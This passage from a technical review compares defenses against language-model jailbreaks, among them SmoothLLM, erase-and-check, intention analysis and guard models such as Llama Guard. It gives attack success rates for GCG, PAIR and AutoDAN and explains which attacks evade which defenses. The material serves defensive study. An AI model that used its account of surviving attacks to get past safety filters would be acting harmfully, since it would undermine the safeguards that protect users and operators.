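Yang and colleagues ran these tests to promote a rival method, and both models date from 2023. They reported 70% for in-context defense against GCG on Vicuna, while Wei and colleagues reported 4%. The teams may have used different versions of Vicuna, numbers of examples and methods of making the attack strings, and any of these differences could have affected the results more than the defense did.

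### Ranking safety above helpfulness

Some jailbreaks set helpfulness against safety, for instance by demanding that the reply begin with an enthusiastic yes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues think that reminding the model that safety matters is not enough in these cases, because the reminder doesn't specify which goal should take priority. Their method, goal prioritization, adds an explicit rule that safety comes before helpfulness.

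The rule comes with two worked examples, a harmless question that the assistant answers and a harmful one that it refuses. In both, the assistant first writes short "internal thoughts" about whether following the user's request would break the rule, then gives its final response. The target model imitates this format in a single call, and the operator can hide the thoughts from the user. A second version of the method trains the model to follow the rule, so it falls outside the definition of a meta-defense.

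Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the prompt version on 1,000 attacks, made by combining 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, and had a trained classifier judge the answers. The table shows average attack success rates, followed by the share of AlpacaEval comparisons each model won without a defense and with goal prioritization.

| Model | No defense | Self-reminder | Goal prioritization | AlpacaEval wins, before and after |
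|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 97% → 96% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 98% → 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 78% → 68% |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 84% → 84% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 95% → 92% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 88% → 74% |
| Llama-2-13B | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 91% → 81% |

Goal prioritization beat the self-reminder on all seven models. That comparison alone doesn't prove the theory about conflicting goals, because the method also adds examples and a written reasoning step, and either might help by itself.

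Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude from the table that stronger models are open to more kinds of jailbreak but are also easier to steer away from them, because both depend on following instructions well. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit this pattern, as they became much safer with almost no loss on AlpacaEval. The weaker Vicuna-7B fits it too. With this defense, 35.0% of attacks on it still succeeded, the highest rate of any model, and it lost ten points on AlpacaEval. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, however. Going from 13 to 33 billion parameters barely helped Vicuna, while Llama-2-7B reached the same 3.6% as GPT-3.5, though it started from a much lower rate and lost 14 points on AlpacaEval.

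### Stating the intention first

Many jailbreaks bury a harmful question in a long and distracting scenario. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, have the target model dig the question out before it answers. In the first of two calls, the model receives the user's prompt with an instruction to identify its essential intention, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, and not to answer yet. The reply must begin with a fixed phrase, "The essential intention of the query is". In the second call, the model receives everything so far, including its own analysis, and an instruction to answer the prompt while keeping strictly to its safety rules. If *a* is the instruction to analyze and *b* the instruction to answer, the two calls are

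*r* = *M*(*s*, *a* + *x*), then *y* = *M*(*s*, *a* + *x*, *r*, *b*).

In intention analysis, the analysis becomes part of what the target model reads before it answers. The method is therefore an added instruction, though the target model writes part of that instruction itself. Unlike the intent version of SelfDefend, intention analysis gives no verdict and blocks nothing.

On five models that were easy to jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 72.7% to 3.8%. On Vicuna-13B, it fell from 82.1% to 1.1%. The rate for the same attacks on that model was 49.8% with a self-reminder and 53.0% with in-context defense. For most of the attacks, the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

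These rates can't be compared with those for goal prioritization because the two teams used different attacks and different ways of judging replies, and the second team used a later version of GPT-3.5. With no defense, 66.4% of attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded in the earlier test, but only 4.0% did in this one. Intention analysis lowered the 4.0% to 0.2%, a small reduction because the rate was already low.

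When Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced the model's stated intention with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, the attack success rate on a set of handwritten jailbreaks still stayed below 10%. The rate rose as more of the stated intentions were wrong, so their content matters somewhat, but most of the protection seems to come from the format of the exchange. The researchers also suggest that the format produces the effect, as it does in some other uses of in-context learning. Self-reminders, which add a safety instruction without the analysis step, were much less effective, leaving Vicuna-13B with an attack success rate of 52.5% on handwritten jailbreaks from the same collection.

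They also found that a model can state the user's intention and still give a harmful answer. Several models stated the intention in nearly all cases, but how often they then answered harmfully varied. On a collection of disguised harmful prompts, the rate was 0.3% for Vicuna-7B and 19.3% for MPT-30B.

The second call made responses to the attack prompts 18% to 70% slower, depending on the model. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also tried putting both instructions into one call, which took about as long as no defense. On the same disguised prompts, Vicuna-13B's rate was 1.1% with either one call or two. The rate for ChatGLM-6B, a weaker model, fell from 45.8% to only 39.0% with one call, but to 6.1% with two.

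The defense lowered AlpacaEval scores by 7.8 points for DeepSeek-67B and 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B. Scores for the other six models improved or fell by no more than about four points, and the researchers describe the effect on ordinary questions as insignificant. Llama-3 had little to gain from the defense, because its attack success rate was only 13.8% without one and a plain self-reminder also reduced that to 0.1%.

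### What the target model finally reads

Suppose a programmer asks, "How do I kill a child process that ignores SIGTERM?" A child process is a program that another program has started, and SIGTERM is the standard signal for requesting that a program stop. The question is harmless, but the words "kill" and "child" look bad together. The table shows what each defense might send to the target model.

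| Defense | What the target model reads | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What is the way to stop a subprocess that does not respond to a termination request?" | One to the helper, one to the target |
| Self-reminder | A reminder to avoid harmful content, the original question and perhaps a second reminder | One |
| In-context defense | One or two dangerous requests with refusals, then the original question | One |
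| Goal prioritization | A rule that safety comes first, one answered question, one refused question, then the original question | One |
| Intention analysis | The original question, the model's own note that the user wants to stop a program, then an instruction to answer safely | Two to the target |

The paraphrase has removed "kill" and "child", which could have triggered a refusal, but it has also removed the name of the signal. The target model might now recommend sending SIGTERM, which the programmer has already tried. The programmer would not know why the answer was unhelpful, and the model would have no way to detect the omission.

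When a defense adds an instruction, the model still has every detail it needs for a good answer, but the added text can make it more likely to refuse a harmless request. In-context defense carries the greatest risk of this, because every earlier request in the conversation was refused. Goal prioritization also includes a harmless question that the assistant answered, which gives the model an example of helping. Intention analysis may even make a mistaken refusal less likely, if the first call interprets the question correctly.

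The same difference explains how the two kinds of defense fail. Rewriting protects even a model with poor safety training from any string it removes, but not from whatever the helper passes on, as Alpaca's 88% shows. An added instruction leaves the whole attack in the prompt, so it works only if the model gives more weight to the operator's words than to the attacker's. In these tests, GPT-4 usually did, Vicuna-7B often didn't, and MPT-30B sometimes didn't even after stating the harmful purpose in its own words. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reactivating Alignment* that some attacks can make a model ignore its safety prompt altogether.

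An operator can both rewrite the prompt and add instructions to it. The synonym-swapping framework compares the original prompt and its rewritten version with known unsafe prompts, then uses the resulting risk score to choose a system prompt, from mild guidance to strict refusal. Because the score also includes the original prompt, a dangerous request doesn't get the mild system prompt just because a synonym happens to make it sound innocent.

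## Why test several altered copies of a prompt?

Perturbation makes much smaller changes than paraphrasing, such as altering a few characters. A small change may stop a GCG string from working, while models often answer ordinary requests well despite typing errors. A single random change might miss the part of the string that matters or alter a word that the user needs, so most of these defenses alter several copies of the prompt and combine the results.

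### One altered copy: retokenization

Jain and colleagues tested a defense that alters a single copy of the prompt, using a technique called BPE-dropout. A tokenizer normally starts from single characters and joins them step by step, following a learned list of merges. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so the target model might receive "study" and "ing" instead of "studying". A model's training data contains many words broken up by misspellings, so this should do little harm to its response to a harmless request.

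Skipping 40% of the merges worked best for two of the three models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer at that setting, averaged over four runs.

| Model | GCG attack | GCG attack, retokenized | No attack | No attack, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

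Retokenization was a much weaker defense than paraphrasing, which had cut the attack success rate on Vicuna to 5%. Retokenization also made Vicuna answer plainly worded harmful requests almost twice as often. Jain and colleagues infer that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their normal tokenization and works less well when the tokens are broken up. A random change can therefore weaken the model's own refusals as well as the attack. Retokenization also lowered AlpacaEval scores, from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

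### SmoothLLM

The best-known defense with several copies is SmoothLLM. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, first measured how fragile GCG strings are. Without a defense, the strings jailbroke Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama 2 51% of the time. Random changes to 10% of a string's characters brought the rate below 1% for some types of change. The defense works as follows:

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change a share *q* of the characters in each.
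2. Send every copy to the target model and collect the *N* answers.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a vote. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the verdict is "jailbreak"; otherwise it is "no jailbreak".
5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the verdict.

The defense can alter a copy by replacing characters at random positions (a swap), adding characters after random positions (an insert), or overwriting one continuous stretch (a patch). The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defender doesn't know whether it contains an attack string, or where.

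If an attack survives in most of the copies, SmoothLLM's last step releases a harmful answer even though its own judge has marked it as a jailbreak. An operator who trusted the judge could withhold every such answer instead. Because SmoothLLM both alters prompts and judges answers, published classifications put it in different categories.

Its name comes from randomized smoothing, a computer vision method that classifies an image by how a model responds to many noisy versions of it. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this method can guarantee that changes to the image below a calculable size won't alter the result. But the proof assumes continuous noise, and a prompt consists of separate tokens, so a guarantee for prompts needs a different assumption.

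### The odds of winning the vote

Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "*k*-unstable", which means that it fails if at least *k* of its characters have changed and works otherwise. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, of which *r* belong to the attack string, and the defense swaps *c* characters in each copy. The probability *α* that one copy defeats the attack is then the probability that at least *k* of the *c* swaps land in the string:

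*α* = Σ C(*r*, *i*) · C(*m* − *r*, *c* − *i*) / C(*m*, *c*).

The sum runs from *i* = *k* to the smaller of *c* and *r*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. This version ignores the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. (The original paper prints C(*c*, *i*) as the first term, apparently by mistake.)

The copies are independent, so the vote is like *N* flips of a coin that lands on the defender's side with probability *α*. The defense succeeds if at least half of the flips go its way:

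Pr(success) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) · *α*ᵗ · (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = ⌈*N*/2⌉ to *N*.

The symbol ⌈*N*/2⌉ means half of *N*, rounded up. With five copies and *α* = 0.7, at least three copies must defeat the attack. The probabilities that exactly three, four or five do so are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to 0.837. The table compares this case with a weaker one.

| Number of copies | *α* = 0.7 | *α* = 0.4 |
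|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.910 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 |

With an odd number of copies, voting helps only if *α* is above one half. Below that, each additional pair of copies makes the attack more likely to succeed. Two copies look better than five because a tie counts as a success for the defense, so an attack has to work on both copies.

The value of *α* depends heavily on *q*. In the experiments, the Llama 2 prompts average 168 characters, including an attack string of 95. For a prompt with these lengths and a *k* of 8, changing 10% of the characters means 16 swaps per copy. *α* is then about 0.79, and a vote over ten copies succeeds about 99% of the time. Changing 5% means only 8 swaps, which must all land in the attack string, so *α* is below 0.01 and the vote almost never succeeds.

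This cliff is a product of the assumption that an attack works perfectly up to a certain number of changes and then never again. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, using 500 harmful requests. Attack success fell gradually as they changed more characters and did not drop to zero. For GCG strings on Llama 2, their fitted curve for *k* swapped characters is

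attack success rate ≈ 0.292 · *e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They call the original guarantee overly conservative, but an assumption that attacks always fail after *k* changes makes a defense look better than it is.

Their replacement assumes only that an attack succeeds with probability at most *ε* once *k* or more characters have changed. This multiplies the lower bound on *α* by 1 − *ε*. In their example, an operator wants to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time and accepts an *ε* of 0.05, which corresponds to *k* = 6 on the curve. They recommend ten copies for a 240-character prompt with a 100-character attack string and 10% of the characters changed. By their formula, *α* is then at least 0.93, so two copies would be enough.

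The new guarantee is only as reliable as its estimate of *ε*, which comes from tests on particular attacks and models. A readable PAIR prompt survives more changes than a GCG string, so it needs a higher *k*. The formula also needs *ε* for each attack string, but the curve gives an average over many strings. If one string in twenty survived every change and the other nineteen survived none, the average would be 5%, but no number of copies would stop the one that survived.

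### What the first SmoothLLM experiments found

With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. It also reduced the success rates of two other attacks that append a string, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to close to zero. With only two copies and 10% of the characters changed, GCG's success rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to 13.9% with swaps, 19.1% with inserts and 39.8% with patches.

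The results for two copies fit poorly with those of the fragility test. An attack succeeds only if it works in both copies, so a single altered copy must have counted as a jailbreak at least 13.9% of the time, whereas changing 10% of the string in the fragility test had cut the success rate to under 1%. One possible reason is that the judge counted harmless replies as jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the question was a series of unrelated words, and that several common judges classify this reply as a jailbreak. The defense also damages the harmful request itself, which the fragility test left intact, and a model may be less likely to refuse a request it can barely read.

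The changes also damage harmless requests. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters in "How do I kill a child process that ignores SIGTERM?", it makes five changes per copy, and more than half of the copies will have at least one wrong letter in "SIGTERM". On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Accuracy at following instructions fell steadily as the percentage of changed characters rose.

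Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote and then answers the original prompt. It removed the loss on instruction-following and kept similar protection against GCG and PAIR. However, the published rule can't be quite right. It answers the original prompt whenever the copies don't produce a jailbreak, even if the prompt is an attack and every copy was refused, so the variant makes sense only if refusals count as a warning.

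### Random masking: counting refusals

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, use the model's refusals of altered copies to detect attacks. The target model first answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user gets the refusal. Otherwise, the defense makes 20 copies of the prompt, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and checks whether the model's reply to each copy begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If more than 20% of the copies lead to a refusal, the system rejects the request. If not, the user gets the answer to the original prompt, so the deletions don't affect its quality.

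This consistency test relies on the target model's own refusals, so it needs no separate judge of harm. Only the first few tokens of each reply matter, so testing the extra copies takes less compute than generating full answers would.

The low threshold stops more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Suppose the model refuses each masked copy of an attack with probability 0.4. A majority vote over 20 copies, with ties counted as refusals, would stop the attack only 24% of the time, while a threshold of five refusals would stop it 95% of the time. If the model refused each masked copy of a harmless request with probability 0.1, perhaps because the deletion had made it unintelligible, the system would reject that request about 4% of the time. For example, a deletion can turn "Do you like apples?" into "Do you apples?", and the model may say it can't answer in the same words it uses for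 a safety refusal.

| Model and attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, masking | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 98.7% | 10.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| Guanaco-7B, GCG | 96.0% | 6.7% | 95.3% → 92.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, handwritten | 98.7% | 12.0% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| Guanaco-7B, handwritten | 94.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% → 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5, handwritten | 82.0% | 8.0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |

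The handwritten attacks took five popular jailbreak prompts from a website and combined each with 30 harmful questions. Their success rates fell about as far as those of GCG, although nobody had tuned their exact tokens. Deleting 30% of the tokens changes a prompt much more than swapping a few characters does, and it may break up role-play instructions while leaving enough of the harmful question for the model to refuse. However, five prompts are a narrow sample.

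Cao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their defense rejects an attack wherever the attacker inserts the extra tokens. The probability that the model refuses a masked copy of the plain harmful request, with blanks in place of the extra tokens, must exceed the threshold plus a correction. The correction is the chance that at least one extra token survives the deletion. At the default settings, it is 0.7 for one extra token, so the model has to refuse more than 90% of the masked copies. For two, it is about 0.91, which raises the required probability above 1, so the condition cannot be met. The theorem therefore covers at most one extra token, while the GCG strings that Jain and colleagues tested have 20, so the main evidence for this defense is experimental.

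### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

Random deletions and misspellings damage harmless prompts because they are made without regard to meaning. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) keep SmoothLLM's vote but make the copies with changes meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. The target model rewrites each copy in one of seven ways. It can correct the spelling, put the verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate the prompt into French, summarize it, paraphrase it, or lay it out in a structured format.

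No single change suits every prompt. Correcting the spelling alters much of a gibberish string but leaves a well-written role-play almost untouched. Summarizing may remove the role-play, but it may also remove a detail from an ordinary question. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the changes for each prompt, rewarding it for refused attacks and for correct answers to harmless requests. It learned to favor summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts. The network is in effect a classifier that determines how heavily a prompt is altered, so mistaking a harmless prompt for an attack makes the answer somewhat worse but doesn't automatically block the user.

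The rewritten prompts also suggest that some GCG strings carry meaning. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 of the paraphrases replaced the attack string with a recognizable instruction, such as a request to write the answer as a poem or as computer code. The other 17 left the string out. People were also shown an answer to a GCG prompt and asked to match it to one of two paraphrased prompts. They chose correctly 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Some GCG strings apparently work for the same reasons as readable jailbreaks, so a helper model that preserves a prompt's meaning may also preserve what makes the attack work.

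### Erase-and-check and its guarantee

Erase-and-check does not assume that adversarial strings are fragile. The defense, described by Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text as harmful or safe. To guard against a string at the end of the prompt, it deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a maximum of *d* tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them, rather than taking a majority vote. The target model never has to answer an altered prompt.

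The guarantee follows directly. If an attacker adds a string of at most *d* tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request, the defense blocks the attack, whatever the string contains. In symbols, let *H*(*x*) be 1 if the filter flags a harmful request *x*, and let *E*(*x* + *z*) be 1 if erase-and-check flags the request with a string *z* added. Then, on average over any set of harmful requests,

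mean of *E*(*x* + *z*) ≥ mean of *H*(*x*), for every *z* of at most *d* tokens.

An operator can therefore certify the defense without testing any attacks, by measuring how many plainly worded harmful requests the filter catches. Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench. Llama 2, prompted to classify the text, caught 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, caught all of 120 test requests. These percentages are also the certified detection rates for requests like those in the test, but a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true miss rate of about 2.5%. They had also trained DistilBERT on other requests from AdvBench.

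The same reasoning applies to two other forms of attack if the defense deletes more combinations of tokens. The table shows how many shortened versions a 50-token prompt requires when *d* is 20.

| Attack form | What the defense deletes | Shortened versions |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix: one string at the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 20 |
| Insertion: one string anywhere | Every continuous stretch of up to 20 tokens | About 800 |
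| Infusion: tokens scattered anywhere | Every set of up to 20 tokens | More than 47 trillion |

For several inserted strings, the number of versions grows as (*nd*)ᵇ, where *n* is the length of the prompt and *b* is the number of strings. For scattered tokens, the guarantee is practical only for a handful of tokens. Kumar and colleagues tested up to six with DistilBERT, and checking one prompt at that limit took 28 seconds.

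Checking more copies also raises the chance of a false alarm. As the defense deletes words from the end of the SIGTERM question, one of the copies it sends to the filter is "How do I kill a child". On harmless prompts written by ChatGPT for the study, the suffix version of the defense still labeled at least 97% correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT had an advantage because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labeled "safe". Llama 2's accuracy fell faster on the insertion version, which checks many more copies.

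Checking only a random sample of the shortened versions saves time but gives up the guarantee, though it can still catch most attacks. In one test, 20-token GCG strings made to fool the DistilBERT filter got every harmful request past it when it checked only the full prompt. When it also checked a random 30% of the shortened versions, it caught more than 90% of the requests.

### Attacks in fluent language

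All of these proofs are hard to apply to a readable jailbreak. A role-play that surrounds and rephrases a harmful request has no separate attack string whose characters a defense could count, and deleting a few tokens may never recover a request that the filter recognizes. *k*-instability is also less plausible here. Harmless prompts survive SmoothLLM's changes only if the model can read through typing errors, and such a model can read through errors in a role-play just as well. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six input-side defenses against attacks that work through meaning, separates defenses whose guarantee has a precise condition from those that make only empirical claims. When an attack falls outside that condition, even a defense with a proof has to be judged by experiment.

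In Robey and colleagues' first results, SmoothLLM nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks but only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, it reduced that rate by a factor of 29.

Ji and colleagues compared the methods on 50 harmful requests. Four of the team had also helped invent SmoothLLM, so its poor results don't come from a rival group. The table gives the success rates on Vicuna-13B of attacks developed against the undefended model, followed by the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that the defended model won.

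| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Semantic smoothing, spelling only | 14% | 52% | 50% | 81.9% |
| Semantic smoothing, summaries only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Semantic smoothing, learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 62.8% |

SmoothLLM stopped every GCG attack but only about half of the fluent ones. On GPT-3.5, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 92% to 60%, far less than the 29-fold reduction in the original paper. The two tests used different harmful requests, which may explain some of the difference.

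The learned choice of changes did best overall, with almost no loss on AlpacaEval. Its training data included other GCG and PAIR prompts, so AutoDAN is the fairer test of how it handles a new attack, and a quarter of the AutoDAN attempts still succeeded. In the spelling row, nearly half of PAIR's prompts failed even though they contain few spelling errors to correct, which suggests that the vote helps even when the changes are slight. Some of those prompts may have worked only on some attempts, so repeated sampling alone could explain part of the drop.

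Erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't cover the most fluent attacks, but the defense still stopped them, probably because it runs a filter on many fragments of each prompt and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. This also explains why its AlpacaEval score fell by 24 points. That drop is much larger than the 2% or 3% error rate that Kumar and colleagues found on their own harmless prompts. AlpacaEval's instructions are more varied, and Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to a high rate of false positives.

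All these defenses did worse when the attacker could target the defended system directly. In that test, 34% of PAIR attacks and 42% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna got past semantic smoothing with the learned choice. The figures were 48% and 56% for SmoothLLM with swaps, and 28% and 60% for erase-and-check. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) later compared defenses and also ran PAIR directly against defended models. PAIR's success rates ranged from 8% to 60% against SmoothLLM and from 2% to 12% against erase-and-check. Erase-and-check again lost much of its helpfulness on ordinary requests.

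## How does checking the answer differ from checking the prompt?

Most of the defenses described so far work on the attacker's prompt, while an output cross-check examines the target model's answer, which the attacker can influence only through the prompt. A jailbreak can disguise a request in many ways, but the attacker gains little unless the answer contains the harmful material.

### What the answer adds and what waiting costs

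Some harmful answers follow prompts that an input check has no reason to block. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the example of a user who asks a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, and a model that suggests stealing one from a zoo. To train their guard model, they had experts separately label 13,997 prompts and the answers to them. The experts marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 answers as unsafe, so at least 678 unsafe answers must have followed safe prompts.

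*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes other ways this can happen. A conversation may escalate slowly, a web page that the model reads may contain an injected instruction, or the answer to a harmless question about pesticide toxicity may drift into how to make the poison.

Harmful prompts also often get safe answers. In the main training data for HaloGuard 2.0, at least 45% of the answers to harmful prompts were safe, because the model refused or kept to harmless information. An input check that blocks every harmful prompt also blocks these safe answers.

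By the time a finished answer is checked, however, the operator has already paid to generate it, and the user has either waited for it or read it unchecked. The answer may also be hard to judge alone. As Lenin and colleagues point out, whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. Many output checks therefore also take the prompt as input, which gives them context but exposes them to the attacker's text.

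### Fixed rules

An output rule searches the answer for a pattern, such as a credit card number or a sentence from the system prompt. It works well for policies that forbid particular strings but less well for policies about meaning, because it can't distinguish an answer that makes a claim from one that rejects it.

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) used keywords to measure whether models repeated false facts planted in the experiment. On these facts, the keyword detector had a false positive rate of 83% relative to a language model's verdicts. It flagged corrections such as "NOT Lyon, but Paris" because they contained the planted word. A defense with the same rule would block the correct answer, and it could also block a refusal that names what it refuses to explain.

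### The target model as its own judge

The simplest alternative to a rule is to ask a language model whether the answer is harmful. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) puts the finished answer into a new prompt with the question "Does the following text contain harmful content" and an instruction to reply that the text is harmful or that it is not. The checker can be a second copy of the target model and needs no extra training.

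They tested the method on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They also compared asking the question before the text with asking it after.

| Checker | Model that wrote the answers | Accuracy, question first → last | Harmless answers flagged, question first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% → 99% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
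| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% → 94.6% | 42% → 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% → 81.8% | 80% → 38% |

Both checkers caught at least 96% of the harmful answers in every condition, so the differences in accuracy come mainly from false alarms. When Llama 2 was asked whether the text was harmful before it received the text, it even flagged an answer to "Steps to open a spreadsheet". Asking afterwards helped a great deal, perhaps because the model was not yet looking for harm when it processed the text.

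Phute and colleagues conclude that the method reduces the attack success rate to "virtually 0", but the sample is too small to support that. A method that misses one harmful answer in a sample of 50 could miss about 10% overall. They also hand-picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 answers, which probably made the task easier, and they could not reproduce the GCG attack.

A later test by Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, was much less favorable. They used a jailbreak that got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 in 55.7% of attempts. Adding LLM Self Defense lowered the rate only to 43.6%, so the check stopped about 22% of the harmful answers. Their 390 questions covered 13 kinds of forbidden request, so many of the answers may have been less blatant than those in the original test.

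*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) reports better results for self-checks, finding that they remained robust against added attack strings that defeated Llama Guard and commercial filters. The type of attack may explain part of the disagreement, but the AutoDefense experiments below show that the wording of the question also matters.

### Llama Guard

An operator can instead use a separate guard model such as Llama Guard, which Inan and colleagues built by fine-tuning Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of their labeled examples. The guard's original policy has six categories of harm:

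- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

Each category has a description of what a text may and may not do. Under the self-harm policy, if a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves, any answer that doesn't direct them to appropriate health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is supportive.

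The input to Llama Guard has four parts: the categories and their descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard first outputs "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it lists the codes of the categories that the text violates.

Each verdict is a single token, so the operator can use its probability as a score:

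score = *P*(first output token is "unsafe" | the four-part input).

Suppose an answer scores 0.3. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would release it, while one who runs a homework helper for children might set the threshold at 0.2 and block it. The operator gets a score for a single category by including only that category in the input.

While training Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that an example violated and relabeled the example "safe". This taught the model to apply the policy in its input rather than a fixed definition of harm. On prompts that OpenAI had labeled under its own policy, replacing Llama Guard's categories with OpenAI's and adding a few examples raised its score from 0.837 to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's Moderation API.

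These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which shows the share of unsafe texts a classifier catches and the share of its alarms that are correct as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.53 on the answers in Llama Guard's data, because about 53% of them are unsafe.

| Classifier | Own test set, prompts | Own test set, answers | OpenAI's prompts | ToxicChat prompts |
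|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead appears only on its own test set, where the labels follow the policy it was trained on. The other two classifiers follow different policies. For example, neither has a category for illegal drugs. Both public benchmarks contain only prompts, so this comparison includes no outside evidence on how well Llama Guard checks answers.

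### Newer guard models

Developers have since released many guard models, usually with far more training data. The table draws on *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark that lists the guards it evaluates, and on Lenin and colleagues for HaloGuard 2.0.

| Guard model | Year | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 7 billion | 13,997 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | not given |
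| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 1.19 million |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 2025 | 20 billion | not given |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 0.6 or 8 billion | 2.80 million |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (English) | 2026 | 0.8 billion | 584,575 |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard accepts a policy written by the operator and explains its verdicts. HaloGuard 2.0, a small guard, had an average F1 score of 83.6% across six English benchmarks for answers. F1 combines the share of unsafe answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Lenin and colleagues report that this score matches the best guards five to ten times its size, but they developed the model, and no other group has confirmed the result.

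The first version of the guard classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of test pairs, each made up of a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right. Although the guard was meant to check answers, it had mostly learned to classify the prompt, so it tended to give both answers the same label.

The guard could learn this shortcut because almost 98% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could predict the label without reading much of the answer. Lenin and colleagues then trained it further on 106,043 new answers, about half of them unsafe. In roughly half of the unsafe ones, the harm began partway through. Averaging the weights of the old and new versions raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 83.6% and removed 38% of the false positives. A guard that scores well on an ordinary benchmark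 may have the same flaw, because harmful prompts and harmful answers usually occur together.

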